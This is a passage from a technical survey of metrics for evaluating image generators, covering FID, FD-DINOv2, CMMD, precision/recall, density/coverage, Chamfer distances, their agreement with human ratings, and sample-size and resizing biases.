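| FD-DINOv2 | −0.98 | −0.76 | −0.93 | −0.50 |
| CMMD (CLIP features) | −0.96 | −0.67 | −0.98 | −0.20 |
| MMD with Gaussian kernel, DINOv2 | −0.93 | −0.46 | −0.95 | −0.79 |

The bedroom results strongly favor CLIP. CMMD, which uses CLIP features, tracks the human ratings almost perfectly, while FID is almost unrelated to them. For faces, however, CMMD has the weakest correlation with the human ratings of all the scores that use CLIP, DINOv2 or Inception.

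### Why are faces different?

FID appears to match human judgments of faces better than FD-DINOv2 does, but neither score's correlation with human error rates is statistically significant, and FID's depends largely on one very poor model. Efficient-VDVAE has an FID of 34.88, against 9.02 for the next worst, and people misjudged only 8.8% of the images in its test. Without this model, Stein and colleagues' values give a correlation of about −0.24 for FID and −0.33 for FD-DINOv2. Both scores rank StyleGAN-XL above another GAN, InsGen, although people misjudged images more often in InsGen's test (25.5%) than in StyleGAN-XL's (16.0%).

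Nine models are also too few for a precise estimate. A measured correlation of −0.50 is compatible with a true value from about −0.87 to 0.25. The strong agreement found on bedrooms has not been reproduced on faces, but the data are too imprecise to show that DINOv2 fails there.

DINOv2's training data suggest one possible cause. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (*DINOv2*, 2023) assembled its 142 million images by starting with curated collections, including ImageNet, a larger version of ImageNet and a set of landmark photographs. They then searched 1.2 billion web images for similar pictures and added the matches. The network that measured similarity had been trained on the larger ImageNet. DINOv2 was not trained to predict ImageNet classes, but ImageNet still influenced which images it learned from.

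Oquab and colleagues also blurred identifiable faces in the web images. An encoder trained on many blurred faces might well be insensitive to small errors in generated faces, but no experiment in these studies tests this. The last row of the table suggests that blurring is not the full explanation, because the same DINOv2 features reach a significant correlation of −0.79 on faces with a Gaussian-kernel MMD, so they must contain some relevant information.

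That row also complicates the finding that the formula hardly matters. Switching from the Fréchet distance to this MMD improves the result on faces but weakens it on ImageNet, from −0.76 to −0.46. KID's cubic kernel, applied to DINOv2 features, gives −0.47 on faces and −0.78 on ImageNet, almost the same as the Fréchet distance, so the difference seems to come from the Gaussian kernel. With so few models, though, part of it could be chance.

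The result also depends on which version of DINOv2 is used. *GPIC* (2026), which introduces a large image collection for training generators, computes FD-DINOv2 with eight versions of the network. They vary in size and in whether they have registers, extra inputs that reduce artefacts in the network's features. The numerical scale changed between versions. Across five generators and a set of real images, the values from different versions had an average correlation of 0.85. Agreement on the order of the five generators was 0.80, where 1 means identical rankings. The choice of version matters much less than the choice between Inception and DINOv2, but it could still reverse the order of two generators with close scores.

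### When the generator uses the same features

Projected FastGAN's low FID came from a link between its training and the encoder used to score it. Some generators now have a similar link to DINOv2. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) trains diffusion models to produce an encoder's features, which a decoder then turns into images. DINOv2 worked best as the encoder, with an FID of 4.81, compared with 6.69 for SigLIP2 and 16.14 for MAE. FID is a reasonably separate check on such a model, whereas FD-DINOv2 would compare images in a feature space closely related to the one in which the model generates them.

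*Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) reports a case where the choice of feature extractor may have affected the result. Its new sampling method had the best FD-DINOv2 in all nine comparisons and the best CMMD in eight. The exception was a test on everyday scenes with SeFi-Image, a generator that works in a space built on DINOv2 features. The generator's standard sampler had the better CMMD there, at 0.559 compared with 0.602 for the new method. The paper considers CMMD the more independent measure for this generator. The disagreement occurred with a generator for which bias in FD-DINOv2 was a known risk, but one disagreement in nine comparisons does not prove that the metric was biased.

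Scoring a generator with an independent encoder can show whether its lead comes only from features shared between training and evaluation. *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* (2026) trained generators using features derived from several encoders, including DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. It then scored them with DINOv2 and CLIP, but treated only CLIP as strictly independent because the two DINO encoders are closely related. Among the generators trained with self-supervised features, the one trained with DINOv3 features also did best on every CLIP-based measure, so its lead did not come only from shared features.

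Yang and colleagues found that the same change to a generator can improve its score under one encoder and worsen it under another. They fine-tuned an ImageNet generator to reduce its Fréchet distance under one encoder, then scored it under others. Fine-tuning with DINOv2 reduced FD-DINOv2 by 79% and the CLIP-based distance by 32%, but raised FID from 3.31 to 4.89. Fine-tuning with Inception lowered FID to 0.81 but reduced the CLIP-based distance by only 10%. Because CLIP was not used in the tuning, the larger drop in CLIP-based distance with DINOv2 indicates that DINOv2 was the better guide. Yang and colleagues still conclude that no single feature space fully captures visual quality, and they average over six encoders.

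Another option is to avoid pretrained encoders. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* trains a small classifier to separate one generator's images from real ones. Its score combines the classifier's accuracy with a measure of how strongly individual pixels affect the classifier's decisions. The score's correlations with human error rates were −0.77 on CIFAR-10, −0.69 on ImageNet, −0.96 on bedrooms and −0.90 on faces, all statistically significant.

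These results are promising, especially for faces, but they may be somewhat optimistic. The paper summarises the pixel effects by their median, the summary that worked best on these same human ratings. With the mean, the correlation on ImageNet was −0.58 and no longer significant. Each generator also gets its own classifier, which raises the earlier objection that the results come from different tests.

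### Choosing an encoder without human ratings

The human ratings cover 41 models but only four datasets. The number of datasets matters more than the number of models for predicting what will happen on a fifth dataset.

An evaluator who had ratings only for CIFAR-10 would have no reason to avoid FID, because FID, FD-DINOv2 and CMMD all have correlations of −0.96 or stronger on that dataset. But FID fails on ImageNet and bedrooms. With ratings for all three datasets, the evaluator would confidently choose FD-DINOv2 or CMMD, yet their correlations on faces are only −0.50 and −0.20, respectively.

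For a new collection of photographs of objects or scenes, these results are a good reason to prefer DINOv2 to Inception and to take a very large gap in FD-DINOv2 seriously. They give little support for ranking models with similar scores. On ImageNet, ADM and StyleGAN-XL have similar FD-DINOv2 values, 203 and 215, but human error rates of 26.6% and 15.3%. The very high correlations on CIFAR-10 are also partly due to the wide range of models, whose error rates run from 9% to 44%. All the rated models date from 2023 or earlier, and current models are likely to be closer together.

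Agreement with human judgment may also be the wrong criterion. Stein and colleagues point out that the model with the best FD-DINOv2 score may not produce the best images for training a classifier, and they leave open whether their findings apply to medical or astronomical images.

Using a second encoder with different training, such as CLIP alongside DINOv2, can reveal that a ranking depends on the encoder. Even if the two agree, both could be wrong, since neither encoder's standard distance correlated significantly with human judgements on faces. Collecting some human ratings for the new dataset is a more reliable check. Stein and colleagues paid each participant at most about £2, so repeating their test with 25 people would cost about £50 per model before platform fees. Rating a few of the models under comparison, including some with similar scores, would show whether the chosen distance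 ranks them correctly.

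## Can realism and coverage be measured separately?

When stronger guidance made the diffusion model DiT's images more convincing but less varied, its FD-DINOv2 worsened. The worse score alone could not show whether the images had become less realistic or more alike. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) attributes this problem to symmetry. FID, FD-DINOv2, KID and CMMD stay the same if the real and generated sets are swapped, so they cannot show whether a model adds things absent from the data or leaves out things present in it.

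Two models with opposite faults can have the same Fréchet distance from the real data, even when there is only one feature. Suppose the real values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two models have the right mean, but one has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other 1.5. Both are at a Fréchet distance of 0.25 from the real data. About 4.6% of real values lie more than 2 away from zero. The narrow model almost never produces such values, while 18% of the wide model's samples are that extreme.

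Researchers often report one number for fidelity (how realistic the samples are) and another for diversity or coverage (how much of the real distribution the samples represent).

### Precision, recall, density and coverage

Precision and recall are the best-known pair of metrics for measuring realism and coverage separately. Precision is the share of generated samples that fall within the region occupied by real data, and recall is the share of real samples that fall within the region occupied by generated data. The exact boundaries of these regions are unknown, so the usual method, which Kynkäänniemi and others proposed in 2019, approximates each region as the union of balls centred on that set's feature vectors. Each ball's radius is the distance from its vector to the k-th nearest neighbour in the same set.

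Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, show that a single unusual sample can create a huge ball and distort both scores. They propose density and coverage instead. With N real and M generated samples, the four definitions are:

- Precision = (number of generated samples inside at least one real ball) ÷ M
- Recall = (number of real samples inside at least one generated ball) ÷ N
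- Density = (total number of real balls containing each generated sample, added over all generated samples) ÷ (k × M)
- Coverage = (number of real balls containing at least one generated sample) ÷ N

For example, suppose the real values are 0, 1, 2, 3 and an outlier at 20, the generated values are 4, 8, 12, 25 and 30, and k is 2.

| Real value | Radius | Ball | Generated values inside |
|---|---|---|---|
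| 0 | 2 | −2 to 2 | none |
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 | none |
| 3 | 2 | 1 to 5 | 4 |
| 20 | 18 | 2 to 38 | 4, 8, 12, 25, 30 |

Precision is 5 ÷ 5 = 1, because the outlier's ball contains every generated value. Recall is also 1, because the ball around the generated value 4, with radius 8, contains the real values 0 to 3, and the ball around 25, with radius 13, contains 20. Yet the model has produced nothing between 0 and 3, where most of the real data lie. Density, at 6 ÷ (2 × 5) = 0.6, and coverage, at 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4, describe the model better.

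The same thing happens with images. When Naeem and colleagues added badly distorted outliers to sets of generated faces and bedrooms, recall rose by more than 11% for faces and more than 15% for bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2%.

Density and coverage are also useful for comparing datasets because their expected values for identical distributions do not depend on the kind of data or the number of features. Expected density is exactly 1. A real ball contains no generated vectors only if the k vectors closest to its centre are all real. In large sets of equal size, each of these vectors is equally likely to be real or generated, so expected coverage is about 1 − 1/2ᵏ, or 0.969 for k = 5. A perfect generator's FID, by contrast, differs from one dataset to the next. Precision and recall also lack this property, and were only 0.68 and 0.67 for two identical Gaussians with 64 features.

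Scores for imperfect generators may not be comparable across settings, even if a perfect generator would score the same in each. When Naeem and colleagues evaluated good-looking generated digits, density was 0.047 with an encoder trained on ImageNet and 0.491 with a smaller, untrained one. Coverage has a separate problem in high-dimensional spaces, where some vectors, known as hubs, are close neighbours of very many others. According to *GICDM* (2026), one generated hub can inflate coverage by falling inside the balls around many real samples.

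Precision and recall are still used despite these problems. *ROMS-IMLE* (2026), which introduces a one-step image generator, reports both, using Inception features and k = 3, to give a fuller picture than FID alone.

### Counting how often, as well as whether

Precision and recall compare the regions that two distributions occupy, but they don't measure how often samples fall in each part of those regions. Alaa and colleagues illustrate this with cat pictures. Most of the real pictures show orange tabbies or calicos, and a few show caracals, a wild species. A model that produced all three kinds, but mostly caracals, could get perfect precision and recall.

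α-precision is the share of generated samples that fall inside the smallest region containing a fraction α of the real data. If the distributions match, α-precision equals α for every α, so half the generated samples fall in the region that contains the most typical half of the real data. β-recall reverses the roles and measures the share of real samples that fall within the most typical fraction β of the generated ones. Integrated α-precision combines the results for all values of α into a single number, which is 1 minus twice the average gap between α-precision and α. Integrated β-recall is calculated the same way.

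Another option is to plot a whole precision-recall curve. In *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (Sykes, Simon and colleagues, 2025), each point on the curve has a weight λ. Precision at that point is the sum of min(λp, q) over all outcomes, and recall is that sum divided by λ. The ends of the curve give ordinary precision and recall. At λ = 1, both equal one minus the total variation distance.

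If the real distribution is a fair coin and the model is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, ordinary precision and recall are both 1, because each coin can produce heads and tails. In the middle of the precision-recall curve, both are min(0.5, 0.9) + min(0.5, 0.1) = 0.6, which reveals the mismatch. But the curve is hard to estimate, since the error bound that Sykes and colleagues derive for one of their estimators worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions.

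### Twelve metrics and a set of simple checks

In a position paper, Räisä and colleagues list six properties a metric should have. It should have a clear purpose and few adjustable settings, and work with the amount of data normally available. It should also have clear lower and upper bounds, stay the same under changes that do not affect data quality (such as a change of units), and be quick to compute.

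Räisä and colleagues tested twelve metrics in six pairs. Three pairs are precision and recall, density and coverage, and the integrated versions of α-precision and β-recall. The other three modify the ball method. Precision cover and recall cover require several samples in a ball, symmetric precision and recall take the lower of two related scores, and probabilistic precision and recall replace the ball's sharp boundary with a gradual one.

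The checks use artificial distributions for which the correct behaviour is known, and a program tests whether each metric passes. In one check, the real and synthetic data follow Gaussians that differ only in their means. The score must be highest where the means coincide and at least 0.2 lower where they are furthest apart in either direction. To pass the stricter test of bounds, it must also be within 0.05 of 1 where the means coincide and within 0.05 of 0 at both extremes. Metrics must meet these criteria in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions. All twelve metrics passed the basic test, but only density, coverage, precision cover and recall cover passed the stricter one.

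The table shows which metrics behaved correctly in a selection of the checks, leaving aside the stricter tests of bounds.

| Test data | Correct behaviour | Fidelity metrics that passed | Diversity metrics that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussians with different means | Highest score where they match | All six | All six |
| The same, plus one outlier | The same | All but precision and symmetric precision | All but recall |
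| Nine of ten clusters fade away together | Fidelity stays level, diversity falls | Precision, probabilistic precision | Coverage, recall cover, probabilistic recall |
| Surfaces of spheres with different radii | Low unless the radii match | Integrated α-precision, symmetric precision | Symmetric recall |
| Two cubes sharing a fifth of their volume | Close to 0.2 | None | None |
| A large difference in one dimension among many | Low | None | None |

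Metrics that fix one problem often introduce another. Density handles the outlier that distorts precision but fails the test with fading clusters, which precision passes. Density met 18 of the 30 pass criteria, more than any other metric, and no diversity metric met more than 13. These totals are only a rough guide because the importance of each criterion depends on the application.

Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current metric can establish whether a model is good in absolute terms. In some checks with 64 dimensions, an integrated α-precision of about 0.5 was the best possible result, but with fewer dimensions the same value indicated poor data. Density was about 1 when the distributions were identical but reached about 200 in some cases where they differed.

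In the test with overlapping cubes, every metric also changed with dataset size, and many were still changing at around 10,000 samples. Dropping incomplete records from one dataset but not another could therefore change the scores even if the models stayed the same.

Räisä and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that artificial data are unlike real data. They reply that such data isolate one fault at a time, and that a metric with many failures in simple settings is unlikely to do well in complicated ones. The second is that some checks may be irrelevant or badly designed. They reply that a great many would have to be wrong for any of the metrics to be judged sound. The third is that an imperfect metric can be useful. They agree, but say that users still need to know which failures might affect their own data.

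These replies justify the claim that the metrics are flawed. They are weaker evidence of how often the metrics rank image generators wrongly, because encoder features may not resemble uniform cubes or the surfaces of spheres.

In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) try to make absolute scores possible. Their Clipped Density caps every radius at the median radius and every generated sample's contribution at 1. In the example with the outlier at 20, this shrinks the outlier's ball to the range from 18 to 22 and lowers density from 0.6 to 0.1. A final step divides the score by the score for real data. Clipped Coverage also caps each contribution, and the researchers calibrate it so that replacing 30% of a perfect set with bad samples should give about 0.7.

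This makes the scores much easier to interpret. However, the calibration for coverage assumes that bad samples fall outside every ball around a real sample, which is reasonable for pure noise but less so for an image with a small flaw.

### Pentagons and damaged photographs

Vashist and colleagues argue that the balls are too large. In their example, the reference set has five points at the corners of a pentagon. The other set has one point at the centre and five at the corners of a slightly larger, rotated pentagon. With k = 1, each reference ball has a radius of 1.18, and together the balls contain all six points in the other set. Precision, recall and coverage are all 1.00, and density is 2.50. The Fréchet distance is 0 because the means and covariances match.

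The sets are obviously different, but eleven points are weak evidence about evaluations with thousands of images, where neighbours are usually closer. Vashist and colleagues used 5,000 real photographs from LAION-5B, a large collection of web images. They converted the photographs to compressed codes, added random noise to the codes and turned them back into pictures. They then compared the damaged pictures with the originals, using DINOv2 features and k = 3.

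At the highest noise level, the damage was easy to see, but precision and recall were still 1.00, coverage was 0.99, and density had fallen only from 1.21 to 1.18. With Inception features and ImageNet photographs, the ball-based scores changed a little more, with precision falling from 1.00 to 0.96 and density from 1.13 to 0.93.

This test is unusually difficult for precision because every damaged picture has its own original in the reference set. A damaged picture counts as realistic if it is closer to its original than the original's third-nearest neighbour is. A generator's flawed pictures normally have no original in the reference set, so the experiment shows that precision can miss visible damage, but not how often it does so in practice.

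The choice of k also greatly affects the scores. The table shows scores computed with Inception features for 10,000 images from iMF-XL/2, a one-step ImageNet generator.

| k | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The images are the same in every row, so a precision of 0.78 can't be interpreted without k. Some increase in coverage is expected as k grows, since even a perfect generator would score about 0.50 at k = 1 and 0.88 at k = 3. In these features, iMF-XL/2 covers the data almost as well as a perfect generator would.

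### Chamfer distances

Vashist and colleagues propose measuring how far samples are from each other instead of asking whether they fall inside a ball. They adapt the Chamfer distance, a standard way to compare three-dimensional shapes made of points:

- Chamfer-Fidelity = average distance from each generated sample to its nearest real sample
- Chamfer-Coverage = average distance from each real sample to its nearest generated sample

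Lower values are better for both Chamfer-Fidelity and Chamfer-Coverage. With k above 1, each sample contributes its average distance to the k nearest neighbours in the other set. In the small example with the outlier at 20, the distances from the generated values to the nearest real ones are 1, 5, 8, 5 and 10, so Chamfer-Fidelity is 5.8. The distances from the real values to the nearest generated ones are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 5, so Chamfer-Coverage is 3.0.

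Vashist and colleagues altered sets of 50,000 real ImageNet photographs to check that the two scores respond to different faults. They compared each set with 10,000 real reference photographs, using Inception features and k = 3. Every image was real, so fidelity should stay the same and only coverage should get worse.

| Change to the 50,000 images | Precision | Recall | Chamfer-Fidelity | Chamfer-Coverage |
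|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.757 | 0.711 | 11.21 | 10.09 |
| 90% of images come from 100 classes | 0.768 | 0.740 | 11.23 | 11.14 |
| 10,000 different images, five copies of each | 0.756 | 0.000 | 11.26 | 10.53 |
| Only 100 of the 1,000 classes remain | 0.752 | 0.362 | 11.15 | 12.99 |

Chamfer-Fidelity barely changes, and Chamfer-Coverage worsens every time. Recall correctly falls when classes disappear, but it rises when most of the images come from a tenth of the classes. It drops to zero when there are five copies of each image, because each image's third-nearest neighbour is then an identical copy, so every ball has a radius of zero.

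### Generators with similar FIDs

The main benchmark uses 100,000 images from each generator and 100,000 reference images. The Chamfer distances in the selection below use DINOv2 features scaled to length 1, with k = 1, and are multiplied by 100.

| Model | FID | FD-DINOv2 | Chamfer-Fidelity | Chamfer-Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 6.67 | 743 | 81.8 | 70.7 |
| IMM, 1 step | 8.11 | 384 | 80.5 | 60.0 |
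| StyleGAN-XL | 2.09 | 318 | 76.2 | 62.6 |
| DiT-XL/2, 250 steps | 1.92 | 109 | 58.0 | 53.9 |
| IMM, 8 steps | 1.69 | 129 | 63.6 | 54.9 |
| JiT-H/16 | 1.65 | 80 | 56.6 | 52.7 |
| iMF-XL/2 | 1.48 | 139 | 61.7 | 54.5 |
| Drifting-L | 1.24 | 213 | 69.0 | 57.1 |

BigGAN has a better FID than the one-step version of IMM, but measuring fidelity and coverage separately shows that IMM covers the real images much better, with similar fidelity. This fits the visible variety of IMM's samples. A developer would know from the two scores that BigGAN's main disadvantage relative to IMM is missing variety.

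StyleGAN-XL and DiT-XL/2 have nearly equal FIDs but differ widely on both Chamfer distances. The same is true of Drifting-L and iMF-XL/2, and the model with the better FID in that pair is worse on every other measure. Vashist and colleagues conclude that small differences in FID are no longer reliable evidence of progress.

These gaps probably come more from the choice of features than from the Chamfer formula. FID uses Inception features while the Chamfer distances use DINOv2, and FD-DINOv2, which uses DINOv2 features without the Chamfer formula, separates the same pairs in the same direction. The last six models in the table are in the same order on both Chamfer distances, so the second distance adds little to their ranking.

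FD-DINOv2 and the Chamfer distances rank some close competitors differently. Priming-L, a one-step model, beats DiT-XL/2 on FD-DINOv2 (88 against 109) but is slightly worse on Chamfer-Fidelity (60.7 against 58.0) and Chamfer-Coverage (54.1 against 53.9).

### Copies, encoders and sample sizes

Chamfer-Fidelity is zero, its best value, only if every generated image has the same features as a reference image, so a program that returned the reference images would get a perfect score. The benchmark draws its references from ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. If a program copied training images at random, about one in twelve would exactly match a reference, and the others would score like real photographs.

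Alaa and colleagues add a third score, authenticity, which estimates the share of samples that are not copies of training data. Using held-out photographs as references would remove the reward for exact matches, but memorised training images would still score as excellent samples.

Near-copies also benefit. In the ImageNet version of the noise experiment, Chamfer-Fidelity correctly increased as the damage grew, but even the most heavily damaged copies scored 10.57. With the same encoder and k, the undamaged, unrelated real photographs in the table of altered sets scored worse, at 11.21, even though they had twice as many reference images to match.

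A low value may also reflect how typical the images are more than how realistic they are. With Inception features and k = 1, iMF-XL/2 scored 10.50 and real photographs scored 10.59, so the generated images appeared slightly more realistic than real ones. Precision has the same problem. In the evaluation by Yang and colleagues, real validation photographs had a precision of 0.75, and every generator in the main comparison scored higher, between 0.76 and 0.82.

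DINOv2 gives a more plausible result. On unscaled features, a real ImageNet photograph is an average distance of 26.8 from its nearest neighbour among 50,000 others. An image from the benchmark's best generator is 28.7 from its nearest neighbour among 100,000 real photographs, even though a close match should be easier to find in the larger set.

Chamfer distances have no fixed scale. For the same kind of comparison between real photographs, Chamfer-Fidelity was about 10.7 with Inception, 31.8 with the largest DINOv2 network and 40.5 with the smallest. Chamfer-Coverage, where lower is better, also improves when the evaluator generates more images, even with the same generator. It fell from 10.57 to 9.56 when the number of real photographs in the candidate set rose from 10,000 to 50,000. The scores therefore lack the clear bounds that Räisä and colleagues ask for. Unlike density and coverage,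 they also have no shared value for a perfect generator. Comparing values from two datasets requires at least a result for real images under identical conditions.

### Do people agree with the rankings?

Vashist and colleagues show example images with large and small distances but report no human ratings. Stein and colleagues collected human ratings, which include three of the same models. People misjudged images about twice as often in tests of DiT-XL/2 as in tests of BigGAN and StyleGAN-XL, and DiT-XL/2 also scores much better than the two GANs on Chamfer-Fidelity. The sampling settings may differ between the studies, and three models are too few to test a ranking.

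In a newer study, Yang and colleagues collected 2,929 votes from 17 people, who compared grids of images for visual fidelity. People preferred the fine-tuned versions of pMF-H and JiT-H to the originals, and Chamfer-Fidelity improved from 59.9 to 52.0 for pMF-H and from 56.6 to 52.8 for JiT-H. The fine-tuned pMF-H, which has the best Chamfer-Fidelity in the benchmark, also did best of the generators against real photographs, though people still preferred the photographs. But FID and FD-DINOv2 also improved for both models, so these votes do not show that Chamfer-Fidelity is the better measure.

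Human votes would help most on pairs of models that the scores rank differently, such as DiT-XL/2 and Priming-L. The experiments with Chamfer distances use only ImageNet and LAION, so tests on other kinds of image are also missing. Faces would be useful to add because FD-DINOv2 did not correlate significantly with human judgements of face images.

Ratings of individual images can test only the fidelity score. The best available evidence on the coverage score comes from experiments such as the one with missing ImageNet classes, where the researchers removed the images and so knew what the score should detect.

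## Why do papers report different values of the same score for the same model?

Yang and colleagues report an FID of 2.12 for SiT-XL/2, an ImageNet generator that turns random noise into an image in 250 steps, while Vashist and colleagues report 1.74. Both groups used the model's official weights and compared its images with the full ImageNet training set. The most important difference is probably the number of images generated, which was 50,000 for Yang and colleagues and 100,000 for Vashist and colleagues.

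### Why small samples raise FID

A finite set of images never has exactly the same mean and covariance as the distribution it came from. The Fréchet formula squares these errors, so on average they increase the distance instead of cancelling out.

A single feature is enough to show the effect. Suppose the real values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evaluator knows both numbers exactly. The model has the right mean but a standard deviation of s, so its true Fréchet distance is (1 − s)². If the evaluator estimates that distance from N generated values, the average result is approximately

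(1 − s)² + (s² + s/2) ÷ N

The s² term comes from the error in the sample mean, and the s/2 term from the error in the sample standard deviation. For a perfect model, s is 1 and the true distance is 0, but the average estimate is 1.5 ÷ N.

The narrow and wide models from the previous section have standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5, and both are at a true distance of 0.25. With 100 values from each, the average estimate is 0.255 for the narrow model and 0.280 for the wide one. The wide model looks worse only because its values vary more. Using the same number of samples for both models does not remove this difference.

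FID has a much larger bias because the covariance matrix of 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, all with some error. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the average FID from N images is approximately

FID∞ + K ÷ N

The FID computed from N generated images is approximately FID∞ + K/N, where FID∞ is the value that an unlimited number of images would give and K depends on the generator. When Chong and Forsyth plotted FID against 1/N for several generators, the points lay close to straight lines with very different slopes. They also trained two GANs of identical design independently, and which one had the better FID depended on N. They concluded that no comparison of FIDs at a fixed sample size is reliable.

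The Inception Score has the opposite bias. A small sample makes the averaged label list look less varied than it is, which lowers the score. The bias is small for large samples. Vashist and colleagues found scores of 330.9, 331.8 and 331.7 for 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 real ImageNet photographs.

### Real photographs with an FID of 4.13

Vashist and colleagues also computed FID for these photographs, which they drew at random from the ImageNet training set. The reference statistics came from all 1.2 million training images, so the true distance was zero.

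| Photographs | FID | FID × photographs | 41,000 ÷ photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.13 | 41,300 | 4.10 |
| 30,000 | 1.37 | 41,100 | 1.37 |
| 50,000 | 0.85 | 42,500 | 0.82 |

The results fit Chong and Forsyth's formula with FID∞ at zero and K at about 41,000. These scores are almost entirely sampling error because the images are real photographs, though Vashist and colleagues note that similar scores would normally be considered very strong for a generator. Chong and Forsyth found that some papers used 10,000 generated images and others 50,000. For these photographs, that difference changes the FID by 3.28.

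How the evaluator selects the images has a smaller effect. A set of 50,000 photographs with exactly 50 from each class had an FID of 0.76 instead of 0.85, probably because fixing the class counts removes one source of random variation.

To remedy this, Chong and Forsyth estimate FID∞. The evaluator generates 50,000 images, computes FID on 15 random subsets of different sizes and fits a straight line to the results plotted against 1/N. The line's value at 1/N = 0 is the estimate of FID∞. For the real photographs, the first two rows of the table alone give (30,000 × 1.37 − 10,000 × 4.13) ÷ 20,000 = −0.01, very close to the true value of zero.

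### Two evaluations of the same models

If K were also 41,000 for a generator, its FID would be 0.82 too high with 50,000 images and 0.41 too high with 100,000, so the two evaluations would differ by 0.41. The last column of the table shows an estimate of FID∞, calculated as twice the published FID for 100,000 images minus the published FID for 50,000.

| Model | FID, 50,000 images (Yang and colleagues) | FID, 100,000 images (Vashist and colleagues) | Gap | Estimated FID∞ |
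|---|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-H | 2.29 | 1.97 | 0.32 | 1.65 |
| SiT-XL/2 | 2.12 | 1.74 | 0.38 | 1.36 |
| JiT-H | 1.97 | 1.65 | 0.32 | 1.33 |
| iMF-XL | 1.82 | 1.48 | 0.34 | 1.14 |
| Drifting-L | 1.53 | 1.24 | 0.29 | 0.95 |

The two papers have 13 models in common, counting fine-tuned versions, and the FID from 50,000 images is higher for every one of them. The gaps range from 0.28 to 0.39 and average 0.33. This implies values of K between 28,000 and 39,000, a little below the value for real photographs. That would make sense if the generated images are somewhat less varied than real ones, as with the narrow model in the one-feature example.

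Sample size is an inferred cause of the gap, since neither group computed a generator's FID at both sample sizes. Different sampler settings could also change the scores, but the settings the papers describe appear to match. Both groups ran SiT-XL/2 for 250 steps and JiT-H for 50 steps of the same numerical method, and the other three models in the table need only one step. Neither paper lists the guidance strength for SiT-XL/2, JiT-H or iMF-XL, but a difference in guidance would be unlikely to produce such similar gaps in models that generate images so differently.

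A different copy of the Inception network is harder to rule out as a cause because it could shift every score in the same direction. Yang and colleagues used the copy in the torch-fidelity software package. Recomputing FID from half of the 100,000 images, with everything else unchanged, would show how much of the gap comes from sample size.

### How large is the gap compared with a record?

Yang and colleagues report FIDs of 1.17 and 1.16 for two strong generators, REPA-E and RAE-XL. The average gap between their evaluation and the one by Vashist and colleagues is more than thirty times this difference. A version of SiT-XL/2 trained with a method called REPA has an FID of 1.42 in the evaluation by Yang and colleagues, well behind both, but 1.03 in the one by Vashist and colleagues. A paper that combined this 1.03 with the other two models' FIDs from Yang and colleagues would wrongly present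 SiT-XL/2 as the best of the three.

A difference of 0.01 could also be due to chance. Chong and Forsyth computed FID 50 times for each of several GANs, using 50,000 new images each time, and found standard deviations between 0.04 and 0.06. StyleGAN's FID had a mean of 4.33 and a standard deviation of 0.04, so reporting the best of ten runs instead of the average would lower it by about 0.06. The more recent models SiT-XL/2, JiT-H and iMF-XL vary less, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 over three sets of 100,000 images, though three sets give only a rough estimate. Even then, two models would have to differ by about 0.03 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

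Scores can vary more on small datasets. *ROMS-IMLE* reports results over three random seeds on a dataset of about 1,000 flower photographs. The best version of its generator had an FID of 13.90 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the worst had an FID of 62.61 with a standard deviation of 2.28.

Chong and Forsyth's warning about rankings seems too strong for current ImageNet models. Both evaluations put the nine shared models that were not fine-tuned to lower their Fréchet distance in the same order, apart from one tie. With K between 28,000 and 39,000, the bias at 50,000 images differs between models by at most about 0.2, so bias alone could reverse a lead of 0.1 but not one of 0.5. JiT-H leads SiT-XL/2 by 0.15 with 50,000 images and by 0.09 with 100,000, and its estimated lead at FID∞ is 0.03. The estimates of FID∞ are rough because calculating them involves doubling one score, which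 also doubles its random error.

### Resizing and compression

The way images are resized before they reach the encoder can change the score. Inception takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so the evaluation program has to resize images of any other size. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that the standard PyTorch and TensorFlow programs for FID resized images badly and differently from each other.

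Shrinking an image correctly means blurring it first, so that each new pixel reflects the whole area it replaces. Suppose an image has alternating black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. Averaging neighbouring pixels to halve its size turns it grey, but keeping only every second pixel turns it entirely black or entirely white, an error called aliasing.

The two FID programs used a filter that stayed the same width however much the image shrank. When a face photograph shrinks from 1,024 to 299 pixels across, each new pixel replaces about 12 old ones, but a fixed bilinear filter uses at most four of them, so about two thirds of the original pixels have no effect on the result. Parmar and colleagues found that hair and glasses became visibly noisier and that Inception's features changed.

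When a generator produces images of 256 by 256 pixels, the evaluation program enlarges them, so this step does not cause the same loss. But researchers may already have shrunk the photographs to 256 pixels when they prepared the training set. A different resizing method at that stage produces different real images, which affects both what the generator learns and what the evaluator compares its images with.

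Compression can also distort the comparison. JPEG files save space by discarding detail that people hardly notice, but removing that detail changes Inception's features. GANs trained on JPEGs learn to reproduce the compression artefacts only partly. Parmar and colleagues found that saving the generated images as JPEGs too could improve FID substantially, even though compression only removes information from them. A model's score could therefore be improved by adjusting the compression setting after generation.

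Converting a dataset to another file format can also introduce errors. Kang, Shin and Park (2022) found rounding errors from converting training images to HDF5, a format for fast loading, and inconsistent evaluation procedures between papers. Switching from FID to KID or CMMD would remove the bias from sample size but not these problems, because the altered images affect any score computed from them.

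### The same name for different measurements

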